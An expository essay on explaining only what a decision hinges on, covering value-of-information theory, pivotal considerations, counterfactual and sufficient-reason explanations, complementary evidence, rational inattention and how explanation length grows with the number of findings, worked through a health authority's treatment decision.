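# Explaining only what a decision hinges on

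## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A machine that works through a question for someone usually produces more than that person can read. It may go through thousands of documents, run thousands of simulations or write many long arguments, and most of what it produces is at least slightly relevant to the question. One proposal is for the machine to tell the person only what would change their decision, which means leaving out nearly everything it found.

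Lawyers, doctors and military staffs have long briefed people in roughly this way, but there is now more to explain. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a small language model forecast each of 59 games in the American college basketball tournament of March 2026, nine times per game. The nine write-ups on a typical game contained 28 distinct factual disagreements that might have altered the predicted winner, and the count showed no sign of levelling off. They have more serious decisions in mind, such as a patient weighing an AI-assisted diagnosis or a researcher deciding whether to accept a machine's changes to a codebase.

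### Writing the choice down

To explain "only what would change the choice", someone must first specify the choice. The usual way is to define a decision problem, which consists of a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and a payoff for each action in each state. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) bases its standard for explaining AI systems on such a problem, and values an explanation by how much it improves the decision it serves. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman complains that many papers on explainable AI never specify a decision problem. When an explanation then fails to help, nobody can tell whether the explanation was bad or the task left it no room to be useful.

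Suppose a health authority can adopt a new treatment or keep the old one. Adopting the new treatment is worth 100 if it works and minus 50 if it does not, while keeping the old one is worth 0 either way. (The unit can be anything that lets the authority weigh health against money and harm.) The authority should adopt the new treatment if the probability that it works exceeds one third. At exactly one third, failure is twice as likely as success, but the loss from failure is half the gain from success, so the two cancel. The authority currently estimates this probability at 0.6, so it should adopt.

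Suppose the authority has a machine that has read every trial report and hospital record on the treatment. Any fact, finding or argument that bears on the choice is a consideration, and the machine may hold thousands of them. Under the proposal, most of them never reach the authority. A finding that lowers the estimate to 0.4 may interest a pharmacologist, but the authority would still adopt the treatment. Evidence that the investigators in the main trial miscounted recoveries might push the estimate below one third and change the decision, so the authority needs to hear about it. The benefit of learning such evidence is called the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker's expected payoff (the average of the payoffs, weighted by probability) rises if they learn something before choosing.

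These numbers rest on many assumptions. An analyst can test some of them by sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see which of them change the result. Here, the analyst could change the 0.6 or the minus 50 and check whether adopting still comes out ahead. That works if everyone accepts the general shape of the problem, but often they don't. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value outcomes, so there is no single estimate to compare with one third. Analysts then sometimes use scenario discovery, which means searching many simulated futures for the few conditions under which a plan fails.

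### Three meanings of "hinges on"

Saying that a decision hinges on something can mean at least three different things. A pivotal consideration is one that would change the decision on its own if it turned out differently. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision, and that change may involve several facts. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are.

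Suppose a woman cancels her barbecue whenever the forecast shows rain or fewer than four guests can come. This Saturday the forecast shows rain and only two guests can come, so she cancels. Neither fact is pivotal, because changing just one would still leave her a reason to cancel. The counterfactual explanation names both facts, because both would have to change for her to hold the barbecue. Yet each fact alone is a sufficient reason to cancel. She could therefore truthfully say that the cancellation hinged on nothing, on both facts, or on either one.

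The following Saturday is dry and six guests can come, and the pattern reverses. Each fact is now pivotal, because changing either would stop the barbecue, and only the two together are a sufficient reason for holding it.

If the size of a change is the number of facts in it, a pivotal consideration always counts as a smallest change, so the counterfactual explanation adds something only where no pivotal consideration exists. But size can also mean the effort a change takes. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software gains little from learning that a younger applicant would have got it. They want algorithmic recourse, meaning steps a person can take to get a different decision from an automated system, such as paying off a debt.

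Decisions without a pivotal consideration are common enough that practical guides allow for them. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017), a guide to arguing productively, mentions people whose position rests on something like eight supporting beliefs, any five of which are sufficient. If all eight hold, no single belief is pivotal. The position fails only if at least four beliefs do, and there are 70 ways to choose those four. There are also 56 different sets of five beliefs, each a sufficient reason for the position.

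Taken most literally, the proposal has a problem with conclusions that have many independent supports. People should feel safest acting on these conclusions, but a machine that reported only pivotal considerations would report nothing about them. If each of three good trials would keep the health authority's estimate above one third without the others, discrediting any one of them would not change the decision, so the machine would list none of them. The authority would get an empty list, which it could also get from a machine that had searched badly. One sufficient reason ("this trial alone is enough") would be more useful, and a counterfactual explanation would be more useful still if the worry is how much would have to go wrong at once.

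### A price on information

The mathematical basis of the proposal is *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper by the engineer Ronald Howard. Howard treated information as something a decision-maker might buy, at a price that depends on the choice it could improve.

An early attempt to run a display on this principle came from NASA. Flight engineers at Mission Control in Houston watched the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens of pressures, temperatures and voltages. If a fault appeared during a critical burn, they had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), a 1995 paper that went online later, describes software that entered service at Mission Control in 1993. The software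 enlarged or shrank the data on each subsystem as the situation changed.

For the next version, they proposed calculating what deserved space on the screen. The computer would work out the best action from the readings already displayed, then the best action with one more reading added. It would evaluate both actions using the probabilities that follow from all the readings it holds, including those not displayed. The difference between the two results would be the value of showing the extra reading, which is zero if the action stays the same. The computer would then subtract the loss from the delay while the engineer reads.

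Without that last step, there would be no reason to hide anything. Free information can never harm an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore it. But human engineers slow down and get confused, and Horvitz and Barry cite the finding that people can keep only five to nine items in mind at once. Their measure covers information the machine already has and the person does not, while Howard's covers what nobody has yet found out. They also left the engineers easy manual access to all the data in the system. The proposal itself lacks this safeguard and should probably include it.

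### Explanations that leave things out

Philosophers and psychologists arrived at a related idea by studying how people explain things to each other. Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with a fire that oxygen and a spark both caused, though normally only the spark explains it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of this research for computer scientists, describes the causal chain that the psychologist Denis Hilton drew for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash. The chain had more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people who explain the crash mention only a handful.

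On the leading account, a contrast guides the selection. Someone who asks why a thing happened nearly always means why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't state the alternative. Lipton's rule, the Difference Condition, is to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of what did not happen. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave it shut, but a useless one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason for that too. Likewise, a consideration that favours adopting and keeping equally does not help the health authority choose between them.

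The explanation for a decision can change greatly depending on the alternative it is contrasted with. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) uses the example of the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the unspoken alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the explanation is the expected loss of life in taking one Pacific island after another. If the alternative is dropping a bomb on North Korea in 1951, the explanation is that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The state of war with Japan was necessary for the bombing, but it doesn't explain why the United States chose the bomb over conventional means, because the two countries were at war in either case.

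In a decision, the contrast is between the options on the list. If the health authority is choosing between adopting something new and keeping what it has, findings about a cautious trial in one region are irrelevant, however good they are, because a regional trial is not on the list. Agenda-setting power is the power to determine which decisions and options people consider at all. Whoever holds it therefore also determines which findings count as worth telling, even without reading them.

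A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. People explain the 1986 Challenger explosion by citing the shuttle's faulty seals, not the oxygen in the atmosphere. According to the theory that Miller reports, they leave out the oxygen because it is present at every launch and they assume the listener knows that. Decision research has a similar concept called complementary information, which is information that bears on a decision and that the person has not already used. Guo and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement in a decision people's own judgement misses, and an explanation can add only what is missing. Most philosophical work on the listener's role in explanation has been informal, but *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) offers a formal account using tools from cognitive science.

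These experiments support the proposal's case for brevity, but they do not show people selecting causes by what would change a decision. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports an experiment with 284 participants, who showed the familiar signs of selecting causes even when they also had to work out what had happened. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose crash story Hilton diagrammed, asked readers to complete an "if only" sentence on behalf of the dead driver's family. Readers who had heard that he took an unusual route home tended to wish away the route, while those who had heard that he left early tended to wish away the early start. Readers who took the side of the other driver's family more often imagined that driver acting differently. People favour causes that are unusual, recent or deliberate, and which ones they notice depends on whose side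 they are on. A machine that copied these habits would give short explanations, but they could easily name the wrong causes for the decision at hand.

The contrast theory itself is also disputed. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter report in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks older theories could handle it if they were. Miller credits Van Bouwel and Weber with an objection that applies more directly to the proposal, which is that some questions have no implied alternative. Someone who is simply curious how a fact fits into the world wants the whole causal chain, not a single difference. An explanation built around a choice gives that person, at best, decision-sufficient understanding, which means knowing just enough to make one given decision as well as if they knew everything available.

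### Cruxes

In argument and forecasting, a sub-question whose answer would change someone's conclusion is usually called a crux. Sabien wrote up a technique from workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Two people who disagree look for a double crux, which is another statement they disagree about. Whichever of them turned out to be wrong about that statement would change their mind on the main question. In a dispute over school uniforms, the double crux might be whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

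Researchers who study forecasting use "crux" more loosely. For Reber and colleagues, a crux is a sub-question on which a model's separate attempts at the same forecast disagree, and whose answer may have altered the conclusion. In *CruxBench*, a test of language models, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) require only that the answer shift belief about the main question. For someone wondering about an American recession, one of their examples is whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or contract within six months. A shift in belief is easier to measure than a change of mind, which is a good reason to use it in a benchmark, but a belief can shift without affecting the decision at all. A trial result that raises the health authority's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 would be an excellent crux by the forecasters' standard, even though the authority would adopt the treatment either way.

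## What value-of-information theory says to leave out

While forecasters judge a crux by how far its answer would move a belief, value-of-information theory measures a finding's value by how much learning it would improve someone's choice. Many true and interesting findings have no value by that measure, which is the best argument for leaving them out. But two findings that have no value separately can be valuable together, so a machine that scored each one alone could discard the evidence that matters most.

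### Pricing a source

The value of a source of information is the expected payoff of the best action after hearing from the source, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s, v for what the source reports, and E for a probability-weighted average. Then:

value = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ] − max_a E( u(a, s) )

The value of a source is the expected payoff when the decision-maker can choose an action for each possible report, minus the expected payoff of the best single action chosen without the report. If the same action is best whatever the source reports, the two payoffs are equal and the source is worth zero. For an ideal reasoner, this value is never negative.

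The health authority estimates a 0.6 probability that the new treatment works, so adopting it has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, compared with 0 for keeping the old one. With perfect information, the authority would know for certain whether the treatment works and would adopt it only if it does, for an expected payoff of 60. Perfect information is therefore worth 60 − 40 = 20, and no study of whether the treatment works can be worth more than that.

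Partial information means learning one uncertain thing while others stay open. Suppose the treatment works only if the main trial counted recoveries correctly (probability 0.75) and the trial's patients resemble the authority's own (probability 0.8, independently). The probability that it works is then 0.6, as before. If the authority learns that the count was right, its estimate rises to 0.8 and adopting is worth 70. If it learns that the count was wrong, it keeps the old treatment. Checking the count first therefore has an expected value of 0.75 × 70, or 52.5, which is 12.5 more than deciding now. By the same method, checking whether the patients are similar is worth 10.

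Sample information is evidence that is only correlated with the truth, such as the result of one more trial. Nearly everything a machine finds is sample information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised ways of calculating its value in the 1960s, at about the time of Ronald Howard's paper.

### Two worthless reports

Suppose the authority can read a report that will move its estimate from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. Adopting is worth 70 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.4, which averages 40, the same as without the report. Neither result takes the estimate below one third, so the report is worth nothing.

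Suppose there are two such reports, independent of each other given whether the treatment works. Both are bad with probability 0.29, and together they lower the estimate to about 0.23. Adopting would then lose 15.7 on average, so the authority keeps the old treatment and avoids the loss. The pair is therefore worth 0.29 × 15.7, or about 4.6. A machine that tested considerations one at a time would have valued each report at zero and left both out.

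A third report of the same kind adds 1.6 and a fourth adds 1.9, so the returns do not fall steadily. A report's value also depends on what the authority has already read. The second report is worth 9.2 if the first was bad but nothing if the first was good, because even a bad second report would then leave the estimate at 0.64.

Economists call sources complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable. (Complementary information is a different idea, meaning whatever the person has not yet used.) Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give the example of a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer and a glance at the clouds are substitutes because they give much the same warning. Temperature and dew point are complements because each alone is a weak guide to rain, but rain is likely when the two are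 close. The authority's checks on the trial's count and its patients are also substitutes. Their separate values add up to 22.5, but making both checks gives perfect information, which is worth only 20.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme case of complements. Two experts hold one signal each, and the answer depends on how the signals combine. For example, the question might be whether two coins landed the same way up, when each expert has seen only one coin. Either signal alone is worth 0, but the two together are worth a quarter on the paper's scale.

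*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived example from medicine, a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of one half, the AI's flag would seem useless when tested alone, even though it can change the decision when the doctor has also flagged the patient.

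A source that is worthless alone can still be worth consulting, because it can make another source more valuable. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that if no possible result from a source would change the decision, learning its result never lowers the expected value of another source and may raise it. The two sources together are worth at least as much as the second alone, and because the first is worth nothing by itself, all of their joint value is credited to the second. In the paper's worked example, a decision-maker with three options is leaning towards the safe one. Source i cannot change this by itself, while source j alone is worth 0.068. After source i, the value of source j rises by a quarter, to 0.085. Source i often cuts the probability of one of the three possible states from about 9% to 3%, and a larger share of the remaining doubt is then the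 kind that source j is good at settling.

They also prove the converse, that one source can make another less valuable only if some result from the first would change the decision. A filter that keeps only findings that matter on their own therefore keeps every source that might make others redundant and drops the rest.

### Testing groups of findings

A machine that has read everything could run the test backwards, removing one finding at a time from the full set and checking whether its recommendation changes. This works with two bad reports because removing either one returns the estimate to 0.4, where adopting is again the right choice for the authority.

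Testing whether each consideration is pivotal on its own fails when there are four bad reports. All four bring the estimate down to about 0.06. It would be 0.12 without one of them, and 0.26 if one had been good instead of bad. The authority should keep the old treatment in every case, so none of the four is pivotal. Starting from a clear decision to adopt the new treatment, the authority would not change its mind after hearing about just one report, but all four together make it clear that it should not adopt.

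Here the machine has to describe a group of reports. Any three of the four are a sufficient reason to keep the old treatment, because no result in the fourth could justify switching to the new one. The counterfactual explanation is that two of the four would have had to be good to justify the switch. Either explanation would fit in a sentence, but finding the right group can take a long search, because a thousand findings contain 499,500 pairs and more than 41 billion groups of four.

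How hard the search is depends on whether the findings are substitutes. Chen and Waggoner show that if they are, fast methods can select a set of a given size worth at least about 63% as much as the best one. For complements, and for findings in general, no method can guarantee any share of the best value without checking exponentially many combinations, even if every finding is an independent coin flip. The proof constructs a decision problem to match an arbitrary pattern of values, so real decisions may well be easier. But Chen and Waggoner also show that no nontrivial set of findings consists of substitutes for every decision, so a machine cannot establish that a body of evidence is safe to filter one finding at a time for all decisions.

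A machine that only has to recommend an action can pool all its findings, update the estimate once and name the better option. It needs to search for small groups of findings only if it also has to explain its recommendation.

Choosing one source at a time can also slow learning. In an example from *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018), a series of people each consult whichever source is most informative at the time. One source is a noisy measure of what they want to know, a second measures it with an unknown bias, and a third reveals only the bias. Nobody consults the third source, because by itself it has no bearing on the question. While the bias is unknown, the second source is less informative than the noisy one, so everyone uses the noisy one for ever. In cases like this, learning can be arbitrarily slower than with the best sources.

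### Small amounts, large stakes

Evidence that barely moves the authority's estimate is worthless to it, because 0.6 is far from one third. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value, so if information is ever useful, its returns must increase for a while. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that, as a result, nobody buys information in small quantities, demand for it jumps as the price falls, and people tend to specialise in producing it. They also give an example in which each observation is worth more than the one before.

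This is a problem for a machine with thousands of weak findings. Each finding may be worth nothing on its own, as each of the authority's two reports was, but many of them together can still decide the matter.

Chade and Schlee spend much of their paper on exceptions to the theorem. Someone who is exactly undecided between two options can benefit from even very weak evidence. A chance of conclusive evidence also has value, however small the chance. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding proof that the treatment fails is worth 0.05 to the authority, because the proof would save it from losing 50.

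Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far beliefs move on average, giving extra weight to large moves. If someone picks the most useful information of each amount, even the smallest amount is worth something, and returns never increase. If they pick the least useful, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing. A machine that can tell someone only a little therefore does better to look for rare evidence that would settle the matter than to pass on frequent weak hints.

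The value of a finding depends on the payoffs as much as on the evidence. Suppose the authority would lose 100 instead of 50 by adopting a treatment that fails. It should then adopt only if the probability of success exceeds one half. The report that moves the estimate to 0.8 or 0.4 was worthless with the smaller loss but is now worth 10 by itself, although the trial data haven't changed. A machine that guessed the authority's payoffs wrongly could therefore leave out the report that should stop the adoption, even if it read all the evidence correctly.

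### Garbling

Some comparisons between sources hold whatever the payoffs are. Garbling a source means adding noise to it or discarding part of it. A clerk could garble a trial report by replacing the number of recoveries with "more than half recovered", or by changing a tenth of the entries at random. Anyone with the original could produce the garbled version without learning anything more about the treatment.

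The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one source is at least as valuable as a second in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. Most pairs of sources are not related this way. If one test rarely misses a treatment that works and another rarely passes one that fails, the better test depends on which mistake is worse. Guo and colleagues note that when the only uncertainty is a yes-or-no question, an analyst can compare two sources for every possible decision by checking a family of two-option choices, one for each threshold between 0 and 1.

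A short brief drawn from a large body of findings is a garbling of it. An ideal reader can never decide better with the brief than with all the findings. They may do equally well on the decision the brief was written for, but may do worse on others.

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers explanations that a program computes from the data on a case and an AI model's prediction. It shows that such an explanation has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has the data and the prediction. The proof applies Blackwell's theorem in both directions. The reasoner could compute the explanation from what they have, and could also delete it after receiving it. The information with the explanation and the information without it are therefore garblings of each other, so they have equal value. By the same argument, even the model's prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who has all the data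 that went into it.

They conclude that anyone who offers such an explanation is assuming that the reader is irrational. "Irrational" is a harsh word for a doctor who has only ten minutes, because the theorem's ideal reasoner knows exactly how every item of data relates to the outcome and spends no time working out what follows. The result also covers only data that the reader already has. An authority that has never seen the hospital records can learn something new from a brief about them. But if the records are unread on its own server, the brief is valuable only because reading and thinking take effort.

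### What a limited reader should get

A theory of explanation therefore needs a theory of the reader. Guo and colleagues propose measuring three quantities before crediting an explanation with anything:

- The theoretic value is how much an ideal reasoner would gain from having the data, compared with having none. It depends on the decision problem and not on any particular explanation, so if it is tiny, no explanation will help much.
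- The human-complementary value is the part of this that people miss without help. To estimate it, they compare what an ideal reasoner could achieve with the data with what the same reasoner could achieve by seeing only people's decisions.
- The behavioural value is how much better real people do, on average, when an experiment gives them the explanation than when it doesn't. It can be negative.

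In the example of the authority and its two reports, the theoretic value of the reports is 4.6. If busy staff adopt the treatment regardless of what the reports contain, the human-complementary value is also 4.6. If a brief leads them to keep the old treatment in half the cases where both reports are bad, its behavioural value is 2.3. The evidence was good enough, so the missing 2.3 is due to how the brief communicates it.

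An explanation can improve a decision without giving any evidence about the case itself. A warning that the AI is unreliable on certain patients, for example, may lead a doctor to rely on what they saw at the bedside. According to Guo and colleagues, readers who perceive the data imprecisely need the main points in a form that is easier to process, while readers who know the odds but choose carelessly need help judging when to trust the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about the problem or the model cannot use an ordinary explanation and would have to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be right.

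To leave out what a reader already knows, a machine must first identify it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) infer it from people's decisions. They assume that any information people use will eventually show up in the pattern of those decisions, and they measure how much an ideal reasoner would gain from seeing a new signal alongside them. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a temperature reading scores low if it has nothing to do with rain or if the person's choices already reflect it. The researchers later tested explanations based on this idea in an experiment.

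Inferring what a reader has seen from its decisions is least reliable where complements matter most. An authority that has read one bad report still adopts, just as it would if it had read nothing, so nobody can tell from its decisions that one more bad report would change its mind. Asking the reader what it has seen would be simple and probably better.

Economists have a more general model of limited readers, called rational inattention, which Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) review in *Rational Inattention*. In this model, people choose what to learn as well as what to do, and they maximise their expected payoff minus a penalty for attention. The penalty is usually proportional to how much the learning reduces their uncertainty, which can be measured in bits (the answer to a fair coin toss is one bit).

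According to the formula, the health authority should adopt the treatment without reading anything if attention reduces its payoff by more than about 44 per bit. At 20 per bit, it should read selectively and accept adopting about 31% of treatments that fail in order to adopt about 99% of those that work. It would then take in less than half of the available information but gain about 13 of the possible 20, before subtracting the loss from attention. It errs toward adopting because refusing a treatment that works lowers its payoff by 100, while adopting one that fails lowers it by only 50.

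According to the model, people should give more attention to questions with higher stakes and to quantities they are less sure of, and should often consider only a few of their options. An efficient reader spends no effort distinguishing two messages that lead to the same action. The authority has two actions, so it needs only two messages, "adopt" and "keep". Applied strictly, the theory therefore implies that the explanation should be left out too, which is uncomfortable for the proposal.

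That works only if the machine knows everything relevant that the authority knows, has the authority's payoffs right, and has earned its trust. If the authority has privately learned that a failed treatment would mean a loss of 100, "adopt" could mean an estimate of 0.4, at which the authority should now refuse, or 0.8, at which it should still go ahead. With the reasons, the reader can check the advice against things the machine could not take into account. A brief that includes them is longer than the theory requires, but I expect most people would want it.

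Rational inattention also predicts that people will rarely check things they feel sure of, even when they should, because they direct their attention by what they already believe. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the model to explain why companies and governments prepare too little for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics. A machine choosing what to show should not copy this pattern. If it finds that the reader is confident in a false belief that affects the decision, it should put that belief at the top of the brief, even though the reader would not have asked about it.

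Leaving information out can improve a decision as well as save time. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models an adviser whose reader finds information costly to process, and who cares only about the quality of the decision, not the reader's effort. Telling the reader everything is always best when there is a single issue, but when there are several, withholding some information can help because the reader then attends to something more important. This is the clearest theoretical support for the proposal, though it assumes that the adviser shares the reader's interest in a good decision.

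Even a short and relevant brief can do harm if it repeats what the reader knows in a new form. Amin and colleagues show that, for common measures of error, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for how badly people use it. They study people who treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap. With little overlap, the advice still helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, it is always best to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

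The health authority could easily make this mistake. Suppose it has read one bad report, which puts its estimate at 0.4, and the machine's brief describes the same report in other words. If the authority takes this for a second bad report, its estimate falls to 0.23 and it rejects a treatment that is worth 10 to adopt. A note of where each finding came from would prevent this, but a filter that kept only facts about the treatment would remove the note.

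## How long the explanation must be as findings multiply

A short brief may grow long by next year, when the machine has read a hundred times as much. Reber and colleagues' list of disagreements about a basketball game was still growing after nine write-ups, but a longer list of things that might matter doesn't necessarily require a longer explanation. Whether it does depends mainly on the rule that turns findings into a decision.

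Sometimes a single finding determines the decision. If the health authority refuses any treatment whose main trial was forged, as this one's was, the explanation needs only that finding, however many others the machine has.

Now suppose the authority follows the majority of 101 findings, each for or against the treatment, and 60 are in favour. No single finding is pivotal, because reversing one still leaves 59 or more in favour. A counterfactual explanation has to list ten reversals, the fewest that would flip the decision. A sufficient reason has to list 51 favourable findings, because if it listed only 50, the other 51 could all be against. With 10,001 findings and 6,001 in favour, the counterfactual explanation grows to 1,001 reversals and the sufficient reason to 5,001 findings. The share in favour is almost the same, but both explanations are about a hundred times longer.

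Instead of such a brief, people would write "60 of the 101 findings are in favour", which fits on one line however many findings there are. But the reader can't check that line without counting the findings. An explanation therefore has two lengths, one for a reader who trusts the machine and one for a reader who wants proof, and only the second can become unmanageably long.

### Pivots and sufficient reasons

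Computer scientists call a sufficient reason a certificate, and they measure a decision rule f by its certificate complexity:

C(f) = max_x min { |S| : every case that agrees with x on the findings in S gets the same decision as x }

Each possible combination of findings has a smallest sufficient reason, and certificate complexity is the number of findings in the largest of these. For a decision made by majority among 2k − 1 findings, certificate complexity is k (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025, *Interpretable DNFs*), so it is 51 for 101 findings.

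Counterfactual explanations can be much shorter than sufficient reasons. If a corridor light has a switch at every door and flipping any one of them changes the light, a counterfactual explanation needs to name only one switch. But nobody can work out whether the light is on without knowing the position of every switch, so the only sufficient reason lists them all. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a rule as a whole, counterfactual explanations never need to be longer than sufficient reasons. If every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k findings, then changing at most k findings can always reverse a decision, unless the rule gives the same answer to everything. This is because any case decided the other way has a sufficient reason of at most k findings, and changing this case to match those findings reverses its decision.

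The sensitivity of a rule, written s, is the largest number of findings that can be pivotal in the same case. For the majority of 101 it is 51, because every favourable finding is pivotal when the vote is 51 to 50. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured that rules with low sensitivity are also simple by other measures, including certificate complexity. Huang (2019) proved the conjecture almost thirty years later in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*.

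Huang's proof treats each possible combination of n findings as a corner of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two combinations that differ in one finding. Huang showed that anyone who picks more than half of the corners must pick one that has at least √n picked neighbours. He built a table with a row and a column for each corner, putting 1 or −1 where an edge joins two corners and 0 elsewhere. He arranged the signs so that half of the table's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how it stretches space) are √n and half are −√n. Deleting the rows and columns of the unpicked corners removes fewer than half, so the remaining table still has an eigenvalue of at least √n. That eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest number of picked neighbours that any picked corner has, so some picked corner has at least √n of them. Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had already shown that this fact about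 cubes implies a limit on how complicated a rule of given sensitivity can be.

Getting from there to the length of a sufficient reason involves flipping groups, which are sets of findings that would change the decision if all of them were reversed together. In the vote of 60 to 41, any ten favourable findings form a flipping group, so the 60 favourable findings can be divided into six non-overlapping groups. Huang's theorem implies that no case has more than s⁴ non-overlapping flipping groups.

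If we collect non-overlapping flipping groups in any case, each containing no smaller flipping group, until no more fit, the groups together make a sufficient reason. Any change outside them that reversed the decision would be another flipping group we could have added. Each group has at most s members, because after the whole group reverses, putting any one member back restores the original decision, which makes every member pivotal. With at most s⁴ groups, the sufficient reason has at most s × s⁴ = s⁵ findings. Nisan had proved the part about collecting groups decades earlier, as Balodis (2026) recounts in *An Optimal Separation Between Certificate Complexity and Approximate Degree*. In the vote, this method gives six groups of ten, or 60 findings, although 51 would be enough.

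If at most s findings can ever be pivotal at once, every decision has a sufficient reason of at most s⁵ findings. When s is 3, that is 243 findings, even if there are a billion in total. The limit may be lower, but *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) constructs rules whose sufficient reasons grow as s³, so the correct power is between three and five. For rules that depend only on how many findings are in favour, *On query complexity measures and their relations for symmetric functions* (2021) gives a much tighter limit of 2s.

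But low sensitivity is a demanding condition when there are a billion findings. Cooper and colleagues show that if every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k findings, then at most 2kᵏ different reasons cover every possible case. With k = 3, at most 81 of the billion findings can ever affect the decision. If a million findings can each matter in some case, the same result implies that at least one case needs a sufficient reason of seven or more findings. So if every new finding can matter in some case, the longest explanation must eventually grow as findings are added.

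The explanation's length can grow very slowly as findings multiply. For example, a field guide could use twenty yes-or-no questions to identify one of 1,048,576 plants, with a single entry for each plant recording whether it is safe to eat. A reader would need at most 21 facts, even though more than a million could matter to someone. Doubling the number of plants would add only one question. Explaining only what a decision hinges on works well when the evidence branches this way, but not when thousands of findings each affect the decision slightly.

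Huang's theorem concerns the largest number of pivotal findings in any possible case, not the number in the case at hand, so a case with no pivotal findings doesn't necessarily have a short sufficient reason. In the vote of 60 to 41, no finding is pivotal, but the shortest sufficient reason still has 51 findings.

The theorem also assumes that every combination of findings is possible. If the authority knows that its evidence always splits at least two to one, no single finding is pivotal, because reversing one cannot change which side wins. Proving which side won would still take more than a third of the findings, and that number grows without limit as findings are added.

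### Reasons that nearly always hold

A reader who accepts a small chance of error can have a much shorter reason. Suppose the authority sees some favourable findings and treats each of the others as a coin toss. With 101 findings, seeing 16 favourable ones makes a favourable majority about 96% likely. With 10,001 findings, about 164 are enough for 95%. The length of this looser reason grows only with the square root of the number of findings, while the strict reason grows in proportion to that number.

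Loose reasons are risky because the same evidence can also support a loose reason for the opposite decision. The authority's 101 findings include 41 against the treatment. If a machine showed the authority only 16 of those, and the authority treated the other 85 findings as coin tosses, it would be about 96% sure that the majority was against. Strict sufficient reasons for opposite decisions can never both be true, so they are safe even when an advocate selects them. A loose reason is only as reliable as its assumption about the omitted findings, and a reader who sees a selected list should not treat the rest as coin tosses.

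Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give a method for finding loose reasons with a guaranteed length. They hold the listed facts fixed, redraw all the others at random, and require that the decision rarely changes. For most cases, their method finds a reason whose length depends on the rule's average certificate complexity and the tolerated error, but not on the total number of facts.

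The method adds one fact at a time, choosing the fact that, once fixed, leaves the decision least likely to change when random noise disturbs the others. A popular earlier method adds whichever fact most raises the chance that the decision stays the same. It fails on findings like the two coins, which are informative only together, because it cannot distinguish them from irrelevant facts and may list every irrelevant fact as well. The noise-based method selects both coins, so it partly solves the problem with complements.

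This result assumes that all combinations of yes-or-no findings are equally likely, which is never true of real evidence. The guaranteed length doesn't depend on the number of findings, but it grows with about the thirtieth power of one over the tolerated error. For a majority vote, the guarantee is useless because the average certificate complexity is just over half the number of findings.

### One decision or many

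An explanation's length also depends on how many decisions it has to serve. In the vote of 60 to 41, a sufficient reason for "most findings are in favour" lists 51 findings in favour. If another official will act only when at least 58 are in favour, a list of 58 serves both decisions. If readers may use any threshold, the list has to show that the count is exactly 60, which takes all 101 findings.

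Readers who trust the machine need much less. The health authority needs only one bit to know whether to adopt. If seven agencies have different thresholds, those thresholds divide the range of probabilities into eight intervals, so three bits would be enough for all of them to know what to do. The probability itself would be enough for any agency, whatever its threshold.

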